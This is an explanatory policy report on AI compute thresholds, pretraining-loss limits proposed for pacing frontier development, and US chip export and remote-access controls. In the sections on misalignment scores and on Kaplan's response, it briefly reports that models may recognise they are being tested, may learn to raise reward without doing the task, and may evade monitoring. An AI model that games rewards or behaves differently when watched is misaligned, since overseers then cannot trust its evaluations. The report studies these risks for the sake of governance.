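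Raising the threshold to 10^26 would roughly halve the median count for 2028. A threshold that moved with the frontier would reduce the count further. Kumar and Manning find that a rule for models within a factor of ten of the largest run so far would cover a median of only 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But a developer could apply such a rule only if it knew the size of its rivals' largest runs, which they may keep secret.

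The AI Act already contains a kind of moving standard. The presumption at 10^25 is fixed, but a provider can rebut it by showing that its model is no longer among the most advanced, and the Commission has said that the level that counts as most advanced will rise over time. As more ordinary models exceed the threshold, more providers will have a plausible case for an exemption. Each case will need a reasoned decision, so leaving the threshold unchanged may spare the Commission the work of revising it but add a good deal of work on rebuttals.

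### Checking the number from outside

The developer supplies nearly every figure in the notification. How much an authority can check independently depends on who holds the weights and who owns the chips.

If the weights are public, anyone can count the parameters, which are one of the two inputs to the first formula. A model with 400 billion parameters passes 10^25 FLOP once it has been trained on about 4.2 trillion tokens. The weights don't show how many tokens were used, so the authority needs the training records to find out. With a hosted model, outsiders can't get the parameter count either unless the company publishes it.

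An authority can learn more from chip records. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented, of what type and for how long, but not their utilisation. In the example, 16,000 chips at full utilisation for 70 days could have performed at most 9.7 × 10^25 operations, so the run must have stayed below 10^26. It passed 10^25 if utilisation was above roughly 10 per cent, and a developer would hardly pay for that many chips and leave them idle nine tenths of the time. An authority can therefore determine whether a run crossed a threshold without any figure from the developer, unless the run is close to the threshold.

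This works only if the chips spent those 70 days training one model. The same bill could also come from four smaller runs, each below 10^25, or from two months of answering customers' questions. If the developer owns its data centre, no outside company has a bill to show. The Commission can demand the developer's records and test the finished model. Tests can show that a model is more capable than its declared compute would suggest, which is a reason to ask questions, but they can't show how many operations were used to train it.

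## Whether training measurements pick out dangerous models

A developer can count its training compute honestly, obey the law and still release a dangerous model that falls below every threshold. How often this happens depends on how well three assumptions behind using compute as a proxy for danger hold: more training compute produces a more capable model, a more capable model is more dangerous, and both relationships stay the same for as long as it takes to write, apply and amend a law.

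The first premise holds well over large differences in compute. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps records of training runs, considers compute a useful proxy for capability because scores on standard tests rise with it. A model trained with a thousand times the compute of another from the same year will almost certainly be better at nearly everything. But a threshold has to separate models that are close together. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP but not one trained with 9 × 10^25, and differences in data and training method can easily affect capability more than such a small difference in compute.

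The second premise is weaker. A model's risk depends on what it can do, what it tends to do, who can use it and what safeguards surround it. Training compute mostly indicates what a model can do, and general ability is only a rough guide to particular dangers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 allowed for this by setting the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold.

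Some recent figures suggest that larger models are less prone to misbehave. Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour gave its small Haiku 5.5 model a score of 3.19 and its much larger Fable 5.2 a score of 2.67, where lower is better, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Two models of intermediate size scored in between. The larger models may just be better at recognising a test, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, acknowledged. The second premise still holds in the narrower sense that a more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves or when a criminal gets to use it.

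Critics attacked the third premise early. In a 2024 essay, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker objected that the American order and the EU's AI Act had both written a fixed compute threshold into law while the relation between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast. Small new models were already outperforming much larger old ones. Few models in use at the time met either threshold, so lawmakers were mostly regulating future models, on the assumption that past trends would continue. Heim and Koessler, writing in the same year, thought that better training methods would weaken the link between compute and risk only gradually.

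### Capability without a bigger training run

OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. Developers train reasoning models to write out a long chain of working before answering, using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores on its capability index began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, and notes that this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning.

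OpenAI's next very large pretrained model, GPT-4.5, disappointed many people when it came out in February 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believed OpenAI itself judged the model worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. GPT-5 followed that summer and used less pretraining compute, so a ranking of OpenAI's models by pretraining compute would have put GPT-4.5 above it.

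The European Commission counts reinforcement learning as training compute, and California's SB 53 counts fine-tuning and later modifications towards its threshold of 10^26 FLOP, as La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* explains. But a small amount of reinforcement learning can improve a model a lot. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and another 10^25 for reinforcement learning is still below California's threshold, and it may have gained more from the reinforcement learning than it would have from doubling the pretraining.

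Training compute doesn't include inference compute, the computation used to run the model. A model with 400 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10^11 FLOP to write one token, so a short answer of a thousand tokens takes 8 × 10^14 FLOP. A user who lets it work on a single problem for 100 million tokens uses 8 × 10^19 FLOP, which is 100,000 times as much as the short answer but only about two millionths of the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the model.

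Some of this extra computing goes into longer reasoning and some into repeated attempts. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *q* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

A model that finds a working attack on a piece of software in 2 per cent of tries has an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one in a hundred independent tries. Real tries are seldom fully independent, so the gain from repetition is usually smaller. Repetition helps most when the user can easily recognise success, as an attacker can when an attack clearly works or fails. A developer that tests its model on a small budget may still judge it harmless and then sell it to a customer with a large budget.

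The remaining route is to use better data, network designs and training methods, which let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. If methods become *m* times as efficient each year, a model that takes *C* operations today will take *C*/*m*^*t* after *t* years. If *m* were 3, a figure chosen only for illustration, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP now would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later, well below the Californian threshold.

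How serious this is depends on what the law is meant to prevent. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is dangerous however many better models exist. The compute needed to produce such a model falls every year, so a threshold aimed at it should fall too. Other worries concern the newest models, because nobody yet knows what they can do. A threshold aimed at those models should rise with the frontier, as it would under the relative rule that Kumar and Manning examined. Over time, a fixed threshold covers more models whose abilities are well known and misses more models with dangerous abilities.

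### Anthropic's disclosure

Outsiders could only guess how far this had gone, because frontier developers keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI estimates the compute used for undisclosed models from their benchmark scores, but this assumes that scores track compute, which is the point in dispute. If an unusually efficient developer gets high scores from little compute, the estimate will be too high.

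On 4 December 2026, Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took considerably less. IT之家 reported that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, said outsiders had generally overestimated the amount. The total includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to a clarification relayed on LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

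In March 2025, Anthropic told the academic Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, a correction that Willison (2025) recorded on his blog. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger. They may well have been, but most of the 2026 models still did not reach the 10^26 threshold.

The disclosure doesn't identify which models were below 10^26. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong user who estimates the compute behind frontier models, pointed out in reply to backslashN that "most" would still be accurate if Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more. The disclosure therefore shows that models near the top, which a safety law is supposed to cover, would escape a 10^26 threshold, but not that the most capable model in the world would.

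McCandlish drew the same conclusion. When Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025, it called the 10^26 threshold a starting point. From June 2026, five months after the law's main provisions took effect, it recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. McCandlish's reasons were that a threshold of 10^26 on its own would miss some capable models, and that it had already left a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules. He also argued that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, and that capabilities could advance even faster as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow. He concluded that policy should consider what models can do and how much they speed up research, as well as the size of a single run.

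Anthropic seems to be arguing for a rule that would inconvenience it. McCandlish expects the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he believes it trains models more efficiently. If so, its rivals' models are already above 10^26, and the change would mainly add Claude models to the list. He can't verify this because he doesn't have the other companies' figures. The restriction to large developers is just as important to the proposal, because it would keep the lower threshold from covering every start-up that can afford 10^25 FLOP, whereas the EU applies the same threshold to companies of any size.

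Lowering the threshold tenfold also helps only for a limited time. If methods improve threefold a year, as in the invented example, a model as capable as today's 10^26 models would fall below 10^25 in a little over two years. The actual rate may also change. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A legislature that revises a threshold every few years would struggle to keep up with that pace.

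### Pretraining loss as an alternative

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed measuring the result of pretraining instead of the computing that went into it. His essay, which OpenAI published, concerns pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

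loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

A model that always predicted the right token with certainty would have a loss of zero. Pachocki calls the same quantity log-perplexity.

Pachocki reported a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4, on a test set drawn from OpenAI's own code. At about 0.76, an OpenAI model began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability (the geometric average) that a model gave to the right token rose from 37 per cent to 40 and then to 47. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 (a probability of about 50 per cent), but says he doesn't know what they will be.

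He proposed that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone might be a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. This would be stricter than a notification threshold, because a developer that reached the limit would have to stop.

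Loss has a clear advantage over compute because it stays the same when a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute. According to the newsletter thezvi, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity preferred loss to compute as a basis for pacing for roughly this reason.

Pachocki admitted four weaknesses in using loss as a measure. Developers use different test sets and training data, so their loss figures are hard to compare. Loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It ignores advances made after pretraining, especially the written reasoning that made o1 and its successors much more capable. And nobody knows how low loss can go, because some of what comes next in any text is unpredictable. He expects smaller reductions to bring larger jumps in ability as models approach that minimum, so developers would have to set their limits closer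 and closer together without knowing where the minimum is.

The problem of comparing losses between models looks solvable. Part of it comes from tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.80 on tokens that average 4 bytes, and another has a loss of 0.95 on tokens that average 5. Per byte, the losses are 0.20 and 0.19, so the second model predicts the text slightly better. Microsoft avoided the problem by running its MAI-2 Base model on the test set of OpenAI, which uses the same tokenizer. The result, 0.819, was close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For other companies, Microsoft suggested measuring loss per byte.

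It is harder to tell what a given loss implies about a model's abilities. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, doubts that Pachocki's history shows that lower loss caused the leap in mathematics, since almost everything about the models was improving at the same time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. An authority might therefore measure loss accurately and still not know whether stopping training at 0.70 would be safe.

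### The weaker model stopped first

Anthropic responded on the day it disclosed its compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

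The first is that it misses reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on a version of Epoch AI's capability index that Anthropic uses internally. IT之家 reported the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss set anywhere between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with the same loss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

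Pachocki partly answers this by saying that pretraining creates latent abilities and the later stages draw them out. GPT-4.5 as released scored lower than o3, but it might have overtaken o3 with equally thorough reinforcement learning, so a rule meant to limit potential could reasonably have stopped GPT-4.5 first. That defence works only if reinforcement learning can't go far without better pretraining. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then most likely build smarter ones without breaching the limit.

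The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that a company can easily make its loss look worse by adjusting how it trains, without making the model less capable. The third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make a model behave in ways people did not intend. A model that learns from rewards may learn to raise its score without doing the task. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). The misalignment scores for Haiku and Fable fit his argument, since the models with more pretraining behaved better, but here too the models may have recognised that they were being tested.

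### When a measure becomes a limit

Kaplan was invoking Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have something to gain from it. While researchers use loss only to guide their work, they want it to be low and have good reason to measure it properly. Once a rule sets a limit on loss, a company near the limit gains from a higher number. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains a model never to write the letter Z. The model would be nearly as useful as before, but it would assign a probability of zero to every token containing a Z. Because −ln *p* grows without bound as *p* approaches zero, its loss on text containing that letter would be infinite.

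An auditor would notice that trick. Subtler ones are harder to judge, because a company might have honest reasons to change its tokenizer or to train a model to predict several tokens at once instead of only the next one. Larsen and colleagues propose that technical auditors read the training code and data, and give the model extra training to bring out any abilities the developer had hidden. They admit that what counts as gaming may sometimes be unclear.

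Compute is harder to manipulate, as Heim and Koessler argued, but models can fall below a fixed compute threshold as training becomes more efficient. More efficient training, which any company would want anyway, was enough to keep most of Anthropic's models under 10^26 operations without any manipulation.

Legal scholars call the broader problem "governance misspecification". Lawmakers write a proxy into a rule, and the proxy fails to serve the rule's purpose because they drafted it carelessly or because the technology changed. Everyone can then comply with the text while the danger grows. Courts can seldom help, because a number leaves them little to interpret. A judge can decide whether a safety plan was "reasonable", but cannot treat 9 × 10^25 as more than 10^26. A threshold's certainty makes it easy to enforce but hard to correct without new legislation.

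Lawmakers can reduce the problem when they draft the rules. The EU gives the Commission discretion to designate or exempt individual models. The performance test that legislators dropped from SB 1047 would also have helped, because efficiency gains would not have weakened it. Both remedies sacrifice some certainty and give an authority discretion, which it needs skilled staff to use well.

### The uses that survive

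Much of Hooker's criticism does not apply to a threshold that only selects models for scrutiny, as Heim and Koessler proposed. If the threshold catches a harmless model, the developer just has to fill in some forms and run some tests. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because nobody then has a duty to examine it. Anthropic's disclosure concerns errors of this second kind.

Since the two errors have such different consequences, the threshold for requiring only notification should be low. On Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, a threshold of 10^25 would cover 84 more models by the end of 2028 than one of 10^26. Suppose, as an invented figure, that a first review costs the developer and the authority $1 million in total. Reviewing the extra models would then cost $84 million. If those reviews had a one in ten chance of preventing a single accident that would do $1 billion of damage,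 the expected benefit would be $100 million, which is more than the cost. At $10 million a review, the cost would be $840 million, which is far more than the benefit. McCandlish's threshold of 10^25 is therefore easier to defend for light duties than for heavy ones.

In November 2026, a report by California's Government Operations Agency recommended mandatory safety standards for major developers, continuous assessment by licensed outside verifiers, and a power to shut down a model that poses an imminent catastrophic threat, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. If legislators impose heavier duties like these based on a compute threshold alone, a model just below the threshold will be exempt from all of them.

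Replacing the filter with direct tests of capability would bring back the problems of late results and developers who prefer not to test. Kaplan's list of measures shows how tests might work alongside a filter. He would track overall capability after training, test whether a model can evade monitoring, measure how much AI is speeding up AI research, and place outside auditors inside the company. He would also have developers wait before using a new frontier model internally to build its successor. This delay partly addresses the problem of late results by giving auditors time to finish before the model is put to its riskiest use. It doesn't prevent theft, which is possible as soon as the weights exist.

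A low threshold also gives an authority the information it needs to notice that the threshold is failing. The public learned in December 2026 that frontier models could be trained with less than 10^26 FLOP only because Anthropic chose to say so despite the competitive disadvantage. An official receiving compute figures and test results for every model above 10^25 FLOP could have seen the relation between them change.

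Limits that require a developer to stop, whether based on loss or compute, are harder to justify on present evidence. Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support a loss limit as a first step. They accept that companies would keep discovering better training methods under the limit, and that anyone who later broke it or stole the methods could catch up very quickly. But they argue that a delay is worth having if the time gained outweighs the faster progress afterwards, and that companies could amend a flawed standard once they had one. They would prefer a version that also limited the build-up of unused methods and had an independent body to judge compliance, which Pachocki's proposal lacks.

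An international agreement to prevent dangerous training runs needs the strongest link between compute and danger. Dangerous models must be impossible to train without a lot of compute, so it is not enough for compute to predict danger on average. backslashN read Anthropic's disclosure as very bad news for such agreements. Nesov was less alarmed. He guessed that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods are about three times as efficient, so a model of that level would still need about 10^26 FLOP, or six months on the 16,000-chip cluster from the earlier example. If methods improved by another factor of ten, 1,600 chips could train it in the same time, and inspectors would have to be able to find a cluster of that size.

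## Chips as a chokepoint: export licences, smuggling and rented computing

A government that wants to limit large training runs can control who gets the chips instead of relying only on what developers report. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and co-authors, 2024) made the original case for this, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) restates it in terms of three properties. Computing power is detectable because a large training run needs a building full of equipment and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable because a seller can refuse to sell chips, and quantifiable because officials can count chips and multiply by their speed. Data, algorithms and weights are harder to control because anyone who has them can copy them.

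Sastry and co-authors also stressed how few companies make advanced chips. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to manufacture most of the world's advanced AI chips, including those Nvidia designs in California. In mid-2025 Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the AI chip market, according to The New York Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wins US chip sales reversal, boosts AI dominance*.

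American export rules can also cover advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology, and a covered chip remains covered after somebody builds it into a foreign server, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The US government can therefore regulate most of the world's supply through a handful of companies, which comes close to meeting Kraakman's condition that wrongdoers have nowhere else to go.

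### The comparison with nuclear material

Several proposals for international AI agreements copy nuclear arms control. Ansari cites the researcher Haydn Belfield's proposal for an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and a chip agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Controlling chips does resemble controlling nuclear material. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, few plants can produce either, and inspectors can track how much a country has.

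Chips are much harder to account for than plutonium. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for one bomb. There is no equivalent figure for chips, because the number needed to train a dangerous model depends on the training methods and on how long the developer will wait. Factories mass-produce AI chips, and most buyers want them for ordinary business such as recommending videos or answering customers' questions. Border guards can detect radiation from a poorly shielded container of plutonium, but a crate of chips emits no radiation and looks like any other electronics. Chips are easier to find once they are running in a large cluster, which gives off heat and draws a lot of power. They can also be used from another continent, whereas a bomb-maker must physically have the plutonium.

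### How an export licence works

The trigger for an American export licence is mainly a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = *S* × *b*

where *S* is the chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second and *b* is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The chips in the earlier 16,000-chip example perform 1,000 trillion operations per second. If they work on 16-bit numbers, their TPP is 16,000, close to that of Nvidia's H100. On 8-bit numbers such a chip runs about twice as fast, but *b* is half as large, so a seller can't lower the score by quoting the speed in a different format. Since late 2023, a data centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more has needed a licence for China.

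Some weaker chips need a licence too, because of how Nvidia responded to the first rules. In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted chips partly according to how fast they exchange data with one another. Nvidia then sold China versions with slower connections. The Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced connection speed with performance density, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the area of the chip, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). That makes it harder for a designer to escape the rule by dividing one powerful processor into several small ones.

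Nvidia then sold China the H20, a chip modified to fall below the limits. In April 2025 the government required a licence for that chip as well, and Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on stock it had planned to sell, according to Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Nvidia CEO meets with Chinese trade officials in Beijing* (2025). Nvidia had lawfully redesigned its chips to stay under a published limit, as the sixth test of enforceability would predict. The bureau took about a year to respond to the first redesign and longer to respond to the H20.

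When an exporter applies for a licence, the Bureau of Industry and Security either weighs the application on its merits or starts from a presumption of denial. In January 2026 the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some exports to China from a presumption of denial to review on the merits. The change covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200. The exporter has to show that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and that its shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of what it ships to American customers. An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each batch before the batch leaves the country.

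The exporter also has to describe how the Chinese buyer will guard the chips and screen its customers, and to list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. These checks are weaker than the laboratory's, because an engineer can measure a chip's speed before shipment, but somebody has to verify in China that the buyer then uses the chip as promised.

Whether a chip gets an export licence can depend more on its route than on its speed. An H200 that goes directly from the United States to a company in China gets a case-by-case review. The presumption of denial still applies if the same company wants the chip for its subsidiary in Malaysia, or if a dealer wants to send it on from a third country. The outcome therefore also depends on who ultimately owns the buyer.

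Compute Law Blog gives the maximum civil penalty as $374,474 per violation. The statute also allows a penalty of twice the transaction's value if that is higher, and prison for wilful breaches. In an invented example, a broker diverts servers worth $150 million and makes $30 million on the deal. The civil penalty could reach $300 million, which would deter a risk-neutral broker if more than one in ten breaches were punished in full. But smugglers can use a shell company that owns almost nothing, so Shavell's problem of offenders who cannot pay applies here too. American courts cannot reach the final customer in China, and the most the US government can do is cut that customer off from further American technology.

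### Two years of reversals

The US government repeatedly changed its rules on which chips compancould sell to China. The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the president. In August the White House announced that Nvidia and its competitor AMD could sell in China if they gave the government 15 per cent of the proceeds, according to AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (2025). The January 2026 rule then made sales of the faster H200 possible. In the three months to late July 2026, customers headquartered in China accounted for $7.9 billion, or about 8 per cent, of Nvidia's revenue, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026).

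The rules on sales to Chinese companies outside China were more confusing. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme with country quotas. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* notes that the older controls stayed in place, including the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Some sellers seem to have concluded otherwise. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance confirming that the licence requirement was still fully in force, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

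According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, nobody outside the trade knows how many chips went to such companies in the intervening year, and the guidance did not make data centres stop using them. An authority that can refuse new shipments still has little power over chips it has already let through.

### Smuggled chips

Estimates of smuggling vary widely because the people who know the figures have reason to hide them. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported in the summer of 2025 that $1 billion of banned chips had entered China since April. The Financial Times published the same figure that July, based on sales contracts, company filings and interviews. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including a share of the server around it, $1 billion would buy 25,000 chips, more than the cluster in the earlier example,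 though they probably went to many buyers. A year at that pace would bring in $4 billion of chips, compared with the $17 billion Nvidia earned in China in its previous financial year.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. This range is too wide for anyone to calculate what share of smuggling the authorities detect, so nobody can tell whether the penalties are large enough.

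Prosecutions give firmer numbers, but only for single cases. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company had pleaded guilty over a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. That is about a sixth of the value of what reportedly entered China in a few months of the same year.

By late 2026 investigators were also looking at Nvidia's customers. The Commerce Department has investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought Nvidia chips, over possible smuggling to China, Observer reported. Nvidia and Megaspeed deny wrongdoing, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. AP's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang faces a widening inquiry as livid lawmakers demand answers* reports that US officials believe a former Megaspeed executive with whom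 Huang had a relationship is a Chinese spy. China's foreign ministry has denied that she passed information to Beijing.

In May 2025, Huang said there was no evidence of any AI chips being diverted. On 1 December 2026, leaders of two House committees questioned him under oath for nearly 12 hours. Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat, said afterwards that Huang had acknowledged that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, though not specifically Nvidia's, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). In his prepared statement, Huang said he believed Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. The committees had not yet released a transcript.

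That defence may be true. Dan Traficonte of Northeastern University told CBS News that Nvidia could have tracked its chips as well as the law allows and still missed a sufficiently sophisticated customer. But a rule that depends on what the seller believed rewards the seller for not looking closely, much as American courts in the 1990s gave online services a reason to screen less. The seller also profits from the sale, so it has little reason of its own to turn away a suspicious customer.

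The government's incentives are mixed too. In 2025 it arranged to take a share of sales to China. According to WXXI News, Huang resigned in November 2026 and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump had lobbied for it. WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* reports that Trump called his intervention "very important". Becker's inequality assumes that the authority wants to punish every breach it can prove, and a chip seller may reasonably doubt that the government does.

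### Renting what one cannot buy

Chinese developers that could not buy advanced chips could rent computing power from chips that stayed outside China, which was easier than smuggling. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips in the mid-2020s, as companies there built data centres and rented the computing power to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The 2023 rule restricted exports "for an entity" headquartered in China but did not expressly mention renting.

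The bureau had advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). But a customer who rents 16,000 chips for 70 days can train the same model as one who owns them, and keeps the weights afterwards.

Since 19 November 2026, a rule on remote access has required exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other restricted countries. At 16,000 TPP each, that is 750 chips, which matches the approximate number of H100s given in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

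At 40 per cent utilisation, 750 such chips would take almost 13 months to perform 10^25 operations, and nearly four years to train the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example. The limit therefore leaves room for small companies and experiments but makes it impractical to train a very large model without exceeding it. It restricts post-training less, because the same chips could complete a fine-tuning run of 10^23 operations in four days.

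A customer can't avoid the limit by spreading one job over several sites. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share a network and operate as one pool. A developer training one model on 21 sites with 750 chips each would have to link them, so their combined capacity would count toward the limit. Separate jobs that never share data, such as generating training text or answering users, could still run on separate sites below the limit.

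The duties apply to data centre operators as well as exporters. If an operator installs chips lawfully and later starts renting them to a Chinese company above the limit, the change of use counts as a transfer that needs permission. The operator is responsible for obtaining that permission, even if somebody else imported the chips. Operators that were already providing such services have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

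On paper, the rule also stops exporters from using ignorance as a defence. An exporter must obtain information about how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough, the bureau presumes that the exporter knew of the prohibited use. The exporter may also have to look beyond the data centre's direct customers, because the bureau counts access through an intermediary that trains models for a Chinese company.

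Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for advanced chips whatever the use, because the American government sees a high risk of diversion there. Companies with American headquarters can still receive chips in these countries if the supplier files monthly reports. They get no such exemption from the data centre rule, so an American cloud company in Malaysia needs permission to rent more than the limit to a Chinese developer. Existing restrictions and the new rule together leave a Chinese developer with these options:

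| Route to computing | Position since 19 November 2026 | What an authority has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Direct purchase from the United States for use in China | Case-by-case review up to roughly the H200, presumption of denial above it | The chip's performance and the buyer's plans |
| Purchase through a subsidiary in a third country | Presumption of denial | Who ultimately owns the buyer |
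| Smuggling | Illegal | Where the chips went after delivery |
| Renting over 12 million TPP abroad | Data centre needs permission, case by case | The data centre's customers and their owners |
| Renting less abroad | Usually free, unless Chinese companies use most of the data centre | Whether separate sites are really one pool |
| Chinese-made chips | Largely outside American control | How many China can produce |

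Two legal weaknesses could limit the rule. The bureau supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it explicit power over cloud services, but Congress has not passed it, so WilmerHale considers it unclear whether the bureau has authority for everything in the rule. The bureau also maintains that its 2023 rule already covered data centres whose main remote user was a Chinese company, and it urges anyone who broke that rule to come forward. An operator accused of an old breach could cite the bureau's earlier advice in its defence.

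The bureau can put pressure on an operator in Jakarta even where an American court has no practical hold over it, because the operator wants more chips, spare parts and the next generation of servers, and the bureau can block them all. This works best against companies that plan to grow, since an operator that already has the chips it needs has less to lose.

### What happened to Moonshot

Within days of the rule, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-east Asian countries, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Business Times. Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, reportedly dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre.

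Moonshot is particularly exposed because it rents the computing it trains on and prefers overseas providers. It usually releases a major model about every six months. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the gap could grow to a year or more if it lost all overseas computing, which would delay its next flagship, Kimi K4, until around mid-2027. Its competitor Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, and the new rule could push that release into 2027.

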